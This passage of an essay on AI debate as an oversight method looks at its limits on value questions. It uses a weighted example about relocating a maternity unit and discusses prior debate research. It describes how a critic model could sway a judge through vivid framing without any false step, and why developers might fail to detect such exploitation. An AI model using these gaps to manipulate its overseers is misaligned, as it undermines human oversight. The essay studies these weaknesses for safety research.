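Many arguments about values contain factual claims that a critic can attack. Suppose a health authority wants to replace a town's maternity unit with a larger one an hour away. A critic might show that the plan counts the same saving twice, or that it uses travel times from a summer timetable. The judge can check either point without deciding how good the plan is.

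Suppose that both sides then agree on the facts. They rate the large unit 8 out of 10 for safety and 4 for closeness, and the local unit 5 and 8. If safety has a weight of *w* and closeness a weight of 1 − *w*, the large unit is better when

$$8w+4(1-w)>5w+8(1-w),$$

which is true when *w* is above about 0.57. A judge who gives safety a weight of 0.60 will choose the large unit, and one who gives it 0.55 will choose the local one. A critic who describes a frightening drive through the snow may move the judge from the first figure to the second. The description may be accurate, and neither verdict rests on a false step that the other side could expose.

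Barnes and Christiano faced a related difficulty, since true claims can together give a misleading impression. They let debaters challenge the overall inference by arguing about which answer is better in light of everything both sides have said. A critic could use the same move to attack the weighing of safety against closeness. But the judge would then have to answer the broad question, which the critic was supposed to make unnecessary.

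Prover-estimator debate has a similar limit. Its last step takes a human judgment as the correct answer, and the mathematics assumes that the same question always gets the same judgment. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, people's judgments of the same moral case depended on which case they had seen first. If a person's answer about how much weight to give safety varies in that way, the assumption fails.

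Requiring stable verdicts may be more useful. If the large unit were better for every weight between 0.3 and 0.8, a critic could move the judge's weight anywhere in that range without changing the verdict. A developer could train only on verdicts that survive such changes and treat the maternity units as too close to call. Someone would still have to decide which range of weights is reasonable, and people with strong convictions may disagree about that too.

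Developers would also find it harder to notice when a critic had begun to exploit the judge, because questions of value have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues used one to measure judge quality, and Elasky and colleagues needed one to compare the critic with the judge. For tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model's verdicts in place of ground truth. That would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but if both models give too much weight to a vivid story, their verdicts will agree and developers won't detect the error.
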